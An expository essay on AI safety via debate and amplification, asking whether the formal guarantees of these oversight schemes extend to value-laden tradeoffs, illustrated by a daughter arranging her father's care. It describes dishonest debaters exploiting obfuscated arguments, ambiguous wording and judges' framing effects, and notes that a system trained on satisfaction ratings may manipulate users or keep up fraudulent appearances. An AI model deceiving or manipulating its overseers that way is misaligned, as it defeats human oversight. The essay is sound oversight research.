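# Whether AI debate can settle value-laden tradeoffs as well as factual disputes

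## Debate, amplification and questions of value

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question or a proposed action, a judge picks the winner, and developers reward the winner in training. In a related proposal, amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for AI systems to answer. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018, hoping to teach machines what people value. But the arguments for the two methods are strongest where a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the debate goes. Many decisions that people might hand to a capable assistant instead involve trading one good against another, and the person handing them over may not yet know which she cares about more.

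### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers train AI systems partly through human feedback, in which people demonstrate a task or choose the better of the system's attempts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can perform them, can only judge the results, or can do neither. A person can label a photograph, so a system can learn by imitation. Few people could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, but people can see whether it completed one, so a system can learn from their ratings. In the third group of tasks, people cannot even rate the result, because the behaviour is too intricate to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice.

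In a 2018 talk in London, Amanda Askell gave the example of an AI system that runs a large set of industrial robots. She could not have told whether the robots were doing a good job overall. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The brief is short and open-ended, and the work involves many decisions with several plausible options each. It also has unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to check the finished product.

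In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training even though the human judges have limited skill and time. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warn that a system trained instead to maximise something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

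### The rules of the debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose to set a second, equally capable system to find the faults in the first one's answers. The simplest version of their game has five steps:

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
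5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing". Usefulness is a separate standard from truth, and it already depends on what the judge wants. Because human time is expensive, developers would also train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most of the debates. For a system that acts in the world, they would hold one debate per action. After training, the debates can stop, and users take the answer the system gives before any arguments are made, which it has learnt to choose by anticipating an opponent's arguments.

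All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who expects a capable opponent does best to open with the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters are then honest in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone.

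The claim would also explain how a short debate can stand in for a very long argument. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters make their strongest move at every step, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't rate individual moves can still learn which of two professionals is probably better by watching them play one game. Theorems from complexity theory make this idea precise, under assumptions that need separate discussion.

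Whether the central claim holds for human judges is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues said at the outset, and the evidence so far is mixed. Li and colleagues describe the main theoretical obstacle, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find with reasonable effort. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that finding a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The widening gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system is another difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap, though success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

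### Alaska or Bali

The first example that Irving and colleagues work through is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska, but the judge cannot tell from that answer alone whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and takes the lead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not considered this, so Alice is now ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Neither debater may switch answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

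This question is about what the traveller would enjoy, but the claims that decide it are about passports, and a call to the passport office would check both. Her taste matters only once, when Bali sounds warmer, and nobody argues about it because the example assumes that she likes warmth.

Irving and colleagues explicitly make a larger assumption, that the judge can rank any two destinations. If she can, they write, perfect play in a two-round debate finds the best destination, because Bob can beat any worse opening by naming a better place. The judge therefore brings her own ranking of places to the debate, while the debaters supply what she does not know about them. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, likewise describes debaters narrowing their disagreement to ever simpler factual disputes until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

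A second version of the example, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019), brings a preference into the argument. One debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but loses when the other points out that it is January. The argument depends partly on a claim about what the traveller likes. But that claim is a true or false report of a taste she already has, and she can check it against her own memory more easily than she can check anything about passports.

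### Amplification

Amplification starts from the same difficulty but uses no opponent. Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the AI system in training X. H receives a question Q that is too hard to answer alone and puts a series of subquestions to copies of X. H combines their answers into an answer A to the original question, and X then trains on these pairs of questions and answers. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. As X learns to give simple answers, H can use them to build slightly better ones, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. The procedure has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard lies in how H combines the pieces, a step that, in their words, "usually involves both facts and value judgments". They give the example of choosing between two designs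 for a city's public transport. Copies of X can forecast ridership, estimate construction costs and look for risks, but somebody still has to decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. They hope that X will also learn those judgements from H. Their experiments could not test that hope, since the tasks were small algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program took the place of H.

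### Three kinds of question

Irving and colleagues built a website for debating a purely factual question, whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Two people see the photograph and argue about it before a judge who sees a blank screen. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which the judge sees accurately. If the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye, the liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and must then explain why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie requires another to support it, until a revealed pixel contradicts one of them. In informal play the honest side usually won.

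Other questions are also factual, but they concern which option gives someone what she already wants. Askell describes a buyer who asks two AI systems which bicycle to get. One recommends a red road bike, and the other recommends a blue fixed-gear bike that costs $100 less. The first points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. The buyer cares so much about the hills that the saving does not matter to her, so the second debater should concede, because it has nothing true left to say that would change her mind. She might never have thought of the hills unprompted, but she recognizes the reason as her own when she hears it, and a debater who told her that hills were unimportant to her would be saying something false.

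In open questions, the preference is unformed or in conflict. Suppose the buyer has never cycled and has no idea how much she would mind a climb, or that she minds both climbing and spending but has never weighed one against the other. The price and the gradient are still facts, but her choice is now a value-laden tradeoff, a choice between options that serve different goods where the facts alone do not determine which is better. The debaters can still argue and the judge can still name a winner, but it is much less clear what the winner was right about. If one debater tells her that she cares more about easy riding than about $100, that statement may not yet be either true or false. A claim about the difficulty of lying gives little protection here, because the statement is not a lie.

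The theory of scalable oversight mostly sets this possibility aside. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that our true preferences are encoded by a function *f*, which takes the state of the world as input and returns the desired action, and that *f* is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI system. This is a fair idealisation for the cyclist who cares about hills, but it is doubtful that such an *f* exists for the undecided one.

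Even so, *f* arguably exists. Irving and Askell hold that the idea of a right answer can be meaningful even when a person cannot produce that answer, because it can mean the answer she would give if her biases were corrected and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They doubt, however, whether this idea is well defined for actual human beings. They also caution that values are entangled with so many facts that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model, so a single request will often contain questions of all three kinds.

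Researchers who work on debate have long known that it might work differently for value questions than for factual ones. Irving and colleagues remark that it is easy to believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs yet remain sceptical about complex moral questions, and they left experiments on value judgement to future work. Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant is safe. They restricted the assistant to conceptual and empirical questions and explicitly excluded value judgements. That restriction is workable for a research assistant, but it would rule out much of the job of an assistant that manages part of someone's life.

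### Arranging a father's care

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to arrange care for her elderly father. The system is an executor, meaning that it will carry out the task and make many choices along the way. She is its principal, the person it acts for, and she would also be the judge if two AI systems debated its plan. The plan could either keep her father at home with visiting help, where he will be more independent but fall more often, or move him to a care facility, where he will be safer but less free.

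Families face this choice often. Up to 40 per cent of nursing home admissions relate to falls and instability, according to the research that *A falls prevention programme to improve quality of life* (2017) cites. The daughter's request contains questions of every kind:

| Question | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often is he likely to fall in each place, and how badly? | Factual | His history of falls, his balance, his medicines, studies of similar people |
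| Can anyone provide help at night in his home, and at what price? | Factual | Inquiries with care providers |
| Which plan stays within the budget that she has fixed? | Factual, about a settled preference | Her limit and the quotations |
| Which facility has the garden that he has always insisted on? | Factual, about a settled preference | His known wish and a visit |
| How many extra falls is his independence worth? | Open | Nothing in the rows above |
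| How far should his wish to stay outweigh her wish to stop worrying? | Open | Nothing in the rows above |

A debate could help the daughter a great deal on the factual rows. Alice proposes the facility, arguing that the father will fall at home. Bob replies that exercise programmes reduce falls, for which there is strong evidence. Alice points out that no local provider offers help at night. Like the passport and the expedited service, these are points the daughter might not have thought of but can check.

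Facts can also change the tradeoff itself. A bad fall often takes away an old person's mobility and independence, so staying at home may protect independence less than it first appears. Sometimes a fact removes the choice altogether. In *One Chance to Get it Right* (2025), which examines how patients in acute hospitals come to move into care homes, one daughter explains that her mother could go home only with somebody there practically all the time, and that no service provides this. The family never had to weigh safety against independence, because only one option was left.

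Suppose, though, that both plans are feasible and the debaters agree on every fact. They agree, for example, that staying at home would mean one more fall a year, and that moving to the facility would mean giving up his kitchen and his own front door. The last two rows of the table are still blank. The daughter may never have had to make this kind of tradeoff, and she may feel drawn to both plans.

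Asking her father may not fill the gaps either. *One Chance to Get it Right* quotes one older man who wanted to be safe and not be a trouble to his family, and another who disliked the idea of a care home but accepted it because his relatives worried and it seemed the only way to stay out of hospital. The relatives often reasoned from the worst case. It is hard to say whether these men preferred the care home, preferred to spare their families, or had two wishes they never reconciled.

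The executor, meanwhile, has to act. Without ever asking her directly, it might go a long way towards deciding whether he stays at home or moves to a facility by choosing whether to book one carer's visit a day or four, fitting a sensor that reports when he leaves the house, or putting his name on a waiting list while a place is free.

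## What the formal guarantees promise and what they assume

The case for supervising such an executor by debate is partly mathematical. Researchers have proved that, under stated conditions, a weak judge who listens to two strong debaters will correctly answer questions far beyond her ability. Each proof models the judge as a mathematical function whose outputs determine which answer counts as correct. How useful the proofs are to the daughter depends on how closely she resembles such a function.

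### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, J, that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. J runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. Computer scientists treat this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

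If J answers a question q without help, it can settle only the questions that a feasible computation can settle, a class called P. If Alice can offer one supporting statement x, the answer to q is yes if some x makes J return 1. This covers a larger class, NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if the puzzle is very large and hard to fill in.

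Next, let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice needs a statement x that wins whatever Bob replies, just as a chess player looks for a move that wins whatever her opponent does. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1, or "there is a move x such that for every reply y, the judge finds for Alice". Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every", and the class of problems grows again.

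| Statements in the debate | Condition for the answer "yes" | Problems that the debate decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | J(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x J(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1 | The next class up, called Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … J(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length solves the problem. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

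For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says that 95 are below 500 and 74 are above. The first figure is right and the second is one too high, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice has to split that half too, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number. J only has to check some sums and test that number. Alice could not have won after claiming 169, so her best strategy was to give the true count.

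J makes no mistakes in this proof and always returns 1 for a prime and 0 for anything else. The mathematician also picks the judge to suit a chosen problem, such as counting primes, whereas a developer starts with a particular person as judge, and optimal debate then decides whatever question her verdicts happen to define. Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy. They do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE, and conclude only that weak supervision need not, in principle, limit what a trained system can do.

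### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one might need an impossibly long calculation to defend a true claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest one has unlimited power, and the judge does much less work than either. The protocols are intended for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and having an expert read every draft in full would be too expensive.

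They also represent human judgement explicitly in the mathematics. The task is a computation M, which they interpret as a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps of M require a human opinion, which comes from an oracle O, a black box that takes a string of symbols (the query) and returns 0 or 1. The debaters and the judge can query O but cannot inspect how it works. O can also stand for search results or sensor readings. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as a black box of this kind.

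The guarantee has two halves:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice who argues for yes wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning down to at most s, whatever she does.

Because c is greater than one half and s is less than one half, repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes mistakes rare. The "correct answer" is the output M would produce if somebody ran it in full and O answered every query.

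One version of the protocol adds cross-examination, in which each debater can be questioned through separate copies that cannot communicate with each other. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements needed therefore stays constant, however long the computation is.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a random oracle, whose responses are like independent tosses of a coin whose bias depends on the query. In their example, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. One debater, Alice, leaves a study out and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a human would call it flawed. If her opponent, Bob, objects, human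 raters judge the study. Alice wins if the fraction who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4, and Bob wins otherwise.

In all of these theorems, "correct" means correct relative to O, so Alice would win if she had predicted the raters accurately, even if they were all wrong about the study. This is a reasonable simplification for the caffeine study, since a statistician could in principle show the raters their mistake, and one can hope that O is usually close to the truth.

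With the random oracle, the honest side wins at least three times in five. The proof requires that M not magnify small changes in O's probabilities by more than a fixed factor K, and the number of human answers needed grows with the square of K. Even for K = 1, the published protocol calls for millions of samples of one disputed answer. Averaging so many samples removes random variation between answers, but not an error that the raters share. If a misleading phrase in the query inclines most of them towards yes, adding raters will only give a more precise measure of that inclination.

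Brown-Cohen and colleagues list some of these limits as open problems. Their model assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any query, which may be too generous. They also write that human judgement is fallible in many ways and that the oracle used in practice is likely to be flawed, partly because developers will replace most human verdicts with those of a model trained on a limited sample. They ask whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of queries, or to a randomly selected set. Both versions assume that each query has a right answer, which the oracle sometimes misses.

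### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

In the example of the primes, Bob always knew which half of the range to challenge, but a realistic Bob might not. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to identify which one. The security of a widely used encryption system rests on the belief that nobody can do this efficiently. Bob loses the debate because he cannot show where the error is, even though both debaters know that Alice is wrong.

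*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to assign them probabilities. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with the answer from O. If Alice has divided the range into 100 intervals and neither debater can tell which one contains a factor, Bob gives each a 1 per cent chance. Alice cannot do better than guess, so she gains very little by disputing his numbers. The proof shows that Bob can always limit a dishonest Alice's reward with computing effort comparable to hers, as long as each claim splits into only a few subclaims. An honest Alice can be sure of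 winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. This condition is hard to meet when two options are close. A July 2026 revision corrects an early preprint, which defined stability incorrectly and had an error in its main theorem.

The new protocol deals with a debater who hides a falsehood, but its last round still consults O, so it leaves open what O's answers mean.

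### One choice, two accepted answers

The following derivation uses these papers' definitions but does not appear in any of them. O takes a string of words as input, so two wordings of the same choice are different inputs. The definition does not require O to answer them consistently.

Consider the daughter again, once the debaters agree that home means one more fall a year and the facility means no kitchen or front door of his own. Someone could put the choice to her in either of these ways:

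- Query z₁: "Is keeping his own kitchen and front door worth one more fall a year?"
- Query z₂: "Is sparing him a fall every year worth giving up his own kitchen and front door?"

A yes to z₁ favours home and a yes to z₂ favours the facility. Suppose that O returns yes to both. A person who heard only one of the questions might easily agree with it. The rest follows in five steps:

1. Let M be a procedure that reads a claim together with a line of argument for it, puts each step of the argument to O, and accepts if O returns yes every time.
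2. Let L be the set of claims for which at least one line of argument passes this check. The 2023 theorems cover sets of this kind and let the debater supply the argument, including its wording.
3. An argument for "home is best" states the agreed facts and ends with z₁. O accepts every step, so the claim belongs to L.
4. An argument for "the facility is best" states the same facts and ends with z₂. O accepts every step here too, so this claim also belongs to L.
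5. By completeness, a debater who honestly defends either claim wins against any opponent.

The theorem still holds. It guarantees that debate will correctly decide which claims belong to L, and both claims do. But belonging to L means only that the judge would accept some argument for the claim, whereas the daughter asked which plan was better. Deciding what belongs to L answers her question only if O never accepts arguments for both sides.

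Bob, the opponent, cannot fix this, however clever or honest he is. In the 2023 protocol he wins by finding a step where Alice departs from O, and she has not departed from it. In the freer game of 2018, he could answer z₁ by reading out z₂. The judge would then hear both wordings, but the two together, in that order, are a third input with its own verdict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judge always sides with the wording she heard last. Whoever speaks last would then win, whether Alice defends home or the facility, so the rules on speaking order would decide where the father lives.

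The prover-estimator debate theorem fails to apply for a different reason. It covers problems where, for every claim, O would accept an argument for the correct answer and no argument for the opposite answer. If O accepts one argument that home is better than the facility and another that it isn't, neither answer meets this condition, so there is no correct answer for the theorem to guarantee.

How often real judges answer like this is an empirical question, and psychologists have studied such framing effects, in which a change of description alone changes a person's choice. The derivation does not apply where the daughter's preferences are settled. If she would choose home under every fair wording, O accepts only one side and the debate can find it. Factual questions are safer for another reason. Careful wording might lead her to accept both that a local provider offers help at night and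 that no provider does, but one of those answers is wrong, and a phone call will show which. But with z₁ and z₂, any further question the debaters could ask her would also be a wording of the choice.

A similar problem arose in experiments at OpenAI in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Human experts debated physics puzzles before a judge who did not know the subject, and a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words by claiming to have meant whatever was most convenient at the time. The researchers introduced cross-examination to stop this, since separate copies of a debater who keeps changing his meaning will contradict one another. Cross-examination would not help much in the daughter's case, because the debater who argues for home would mean the same thing by z₁ every time he was asked.

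Barnes and colleagues also observed that a dishonest debater often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. Several of their questions turned out to be underspecified, because they noticed a reasonable case for a second answer while constructing the dishonest side's argument. They hoped to fix such questions by changing the set-up so that only one answer was correct. That is sensible for a puzzle about a melting ice cube. The daughter could specify the layout of the house or the size of her budget more exactly, but specifying how much a fall matters compared with a front door would amount to making the decision.

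A developer might instead fix the wording in advance. The debate would then have one output, but whoever wrote the question, in practice perhaps the executor, would strongly influence it. Requiring a claim to pass under every reasonable wording would be fairer, though in this case neither claim would pass. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest another approach while developing proofs that need one AI system instead of two. Their method works when the final output stays the same even if a small fraction of O's answers change, and they propose ensuring this by rephrasing a question, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This is good advice if the rephrased questions all measure the same thing, but if half resemble z₁ and half resemble z₂, the majority depends on which phrasings someone chose to include.

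### Human input in a safety case

The theorems take O as given, so a developer who wants to rely on debate also has to argue that O's answers are good. To set out what that would involve, Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation that works through the whole tree of arguments and puts every branch to a judge. Debate is a shortcut to that computation's output. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full computation and that those answers are mostly true.

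Whether the answers are true depends partly on the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they are concerned with mistakes that lean in one direction. They require human input to have "bounded systematic error with respect to reality". The model that imitates the judges must also have bounded systematic error relative to them. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

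Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates to gather evidence about systematic error in the judges' verdicts. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. Where there are none, they can at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether they show any known bias. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some biases may be unknown, that results from mathematics may not carry over to other fields, and that nobody has established how much systematic error is acceptable.

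For most of the daughter's questions, it is easy to say what "reality" would be. The reality about help at night is what the local providers offer. The reality about the garden is the wish that her father has expressed for years. An error is a gap between the answer she gives and one of these facts, and a researcher could measure it. For the exchange between falls and independence, there are several candidates, and none of them is satisfactory as it stands:

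- Reality could be whatever she answers. Her systematic error is then zero by definition, whichever wording she hears. It would also be zero if a debater had manipulated her, so the requirement would no longer exclude anything.
- It could be her answer to one privileged wording. Somebody would then have to explain why z₁ deserves that status and z₂ does not, or the reverse.
- It could be a moral fact that does not depend on her at all. Error would then be well defined and possibly large, but trial debates could not measure it, because no one has the list of correct answers.
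- It could be the answer that she would reach after long reflection. This is the most promising candidate, but it helps only if reflection would lead her to a single answer.

Irving and colleagues (2018) remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. An unformed preference is a harder case, because there may not yet be anything to reveal. A researcher could still ask some judges z₁ and others z₂. If both groups mostly said yes, she would know that the wording affected the verdict. But she would have to choose one of the four definitions before she could say how far either group was from the truth.

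Buhl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by excluding value judgements from their system's scope. They do mention a rule change that could help with biased judges, which would let debaters block claims on which humans are likely to be systematically wrong. Under this rule, the debater arguing for home in the daughter's case would have good reason to block z₂, and the one arguing for the facility would have equally good reason to block z₁, leaving the daughter with the agreed facts and no verdict.

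## Close tradeoffs and goods that cannot be compared

The daughter's decision rests on many considerations, but a debate follows only one line of argument. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. The two then narrow the dispute until they are arguing about a single consideration.

Suppose for now that the daughter can say exactly, in points, how much everything matters to her. Alice, arguing for home, gives it 6 points for the kitchen and front door, 3 for friends nearby and 2 for a doctor who knows him. She gives the facility 5 points for fewer falls and 2 for help at night, so home wins by 11 to 7. If the facility is better, at least one of these figures is wrong or Alice has left something out. Bob wins if he shows one such mistake, and he can ignore the rest of her case, whereas in a debating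 contest he would lose marks for every argument he failed to answer. Where evidence is uncertain, Alice also states her confidence in each claim, so Bob can attack a weak claim only if she has overstated it. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find these rules unintuitive. A judge may go on believing a debater's most moving claim even after the opponent has shown that another of the debater's claims was misleading.

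Irving and colleagues write that zooming in works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure that it gives the right result in general. It could fail in the father's case, for example. Friends nearby may be worth 3 points while he can walk to see them, and almost nothing after a bad fall. Alice's total could then be wrong even if each figure was right on its own. Bob could object to how Alice combined the figures, but the judge would then have to weigh several considerations together, which the debate was supposed to let her avoid.

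### Rejecting sensitive claims

Li and colleagues have designed a protocol for arguments that combine many pieces of evidence. The debaters first agree on a simple rule that gives the answer to a claim once the answers to its sub-claims are known. In their example, a statistical assumption is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. The debate then runs as follows:

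1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is, meaning how easily it would flip if a few of the sub-claims were wrong. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to split that one in turn.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the judge's.

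Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one claim at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, and ten separate checks would expose her about 94 per cent of the time. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with a random check, and he could be certain only by checking all 50.

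Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this reasoning to other rules for combining sub-claims. A block is a set of sub-claims that would flip the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. If Bob uses weights with that total and picks one sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

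| Alice's claim | Fewest errors that would flip it | ρ | Bob's chance per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority holds, with 66 of 99 sub-claims true | 17 | About 3.9 | About 26% |
| A majority holds, with 50 of 99 sub-claims true | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and the conclusion needs every one | 1 | 99 | About 1% |

If the debate has d levels, Bob has to find an error at each level, so his chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. Catching one reliably therefore takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is about 64 debates, whereas a judge who examined every sub-claim at the bottom would have to answer almost a million questions. With three levels and ρ = 50, it is about 125,000 debates.

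Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human answers. If a checker asks fewer questions, two possible judges can differ only on questions it seldom asks and still reach opposite conclusions. The checker will usually fail to tell them apart. The single-system method of Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation, and they call an output that a few changed human answers would reverse "not very meaningful".

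### Nearly balanced choices

Li and colleagues do not discuss value-laden tradeoffs, but their result applies to them fairly directly. If home scores 11 points and the facility scores 7, Alice's figures must be wrong by four points in total to change the conclusion. If home scores 11 and the facility scores 10.8, an error of 0.2 points is enough. Bob can then object that the claim is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses. He could have defeated the opposite claim with the same objection, so his win is no evidence that the facility is better.

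The debaters could agree on a higher limit for ρ and run more checks. That would help if the judge's answers were accurate, but few people can say how much they value a front door to within a fifth of a point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose prover-estimator protocol excludes the same sensitive claims, hope that important questions fall into two classes. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a computer can check the steps. Empirical science relies on fuzzy judgements, but usually on enough of them that a few errors don't change the conclusion. A close tradeoff fits neither class, because it relies on fuzzy judgements and a small error in any of them can reverse the result.

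Sometimes another argument avoids the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice needs only one way of splitting her claim that is not too sensitive. The daughter might find the two plans almost equally attractive, but see that her father could try living at home for three months and still move later, whereas he could not go back once the family had sold his house. If that difference matters enough, the choice is no longer close.

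A mistake also matters less when two options really are nearly tied. If home is worth 11 points and the facility 10.8, the daughter loses only 0.2 points by choosing the facility. Factual questions are different, since a researcher who wrongly concludes that most papers support an assumption is just as wrong whether the true count is 49 or 20.

But a real daughter, unlike the one described so far, has no points to work with. The protocol requires everybody to accept a rule for combining sub-claims before the debate begins, and in her case that rule is the matter in dispute. If his independence could reasonably count for anything between 3 and 9 points, home might be much better than the facility or much worse. The plans would then seem balanced because the weight is so uncertain, and the choice between them could matter a great deal. It would be useful to be able to tell this situation from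 a near-tie.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers test whether two options are equally good by asking whether a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

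Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* gives an example similar to Alaska or Bali. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between an exciting but expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper trip to the beaches of Florida. She judges that neither holiday is better overall. Now suppose the Churchill trip costs 5 kronor more, about 50 euro cents, which makes it slightly worse than before. If the original Churchill trip and Florida had been equally good, the Churchill trip at the higher price would have to be worse than Florida. But it is hard to believe that 5 kronor could make Churchill worse than Florida, so the original two were not equally good.

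The daughter can run the same test. Suppose the facility adds a free weekly haircut, which her father would like. The offer is now better than before, so if the plans had been tied, the haircut should decide where he lives. If she finds that absurd and still cannot choose, then neither plan is better and they are not equally good. This relation is incomparability, though the terminology varies. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers use "incommensurable" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. Many use "incommensurable" for the relation described here and keep "incomparable" for cases where no positive comparison of any kind holds.

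Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Raz thinks such options often cannot be compared. He adds that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something, since people offered money to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant and don't weigh the offer. On this view, a daughter who will not say how many falls a front door is worth is not necessarily evading the question.

Ruth Chang holds that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with somebody clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang argues, though critics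 disagree, that one small step along a single dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes that Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo as well.

John Broome argues that these cases are vague, in the way that it may be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Erik Carlson offers a counterexample in which two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equal in everything that clearly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. Beth is definitely not the better philosopher. It is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, so there may be no definite answer to whether Alf is better than Beth. Yet the principle implies that he is.

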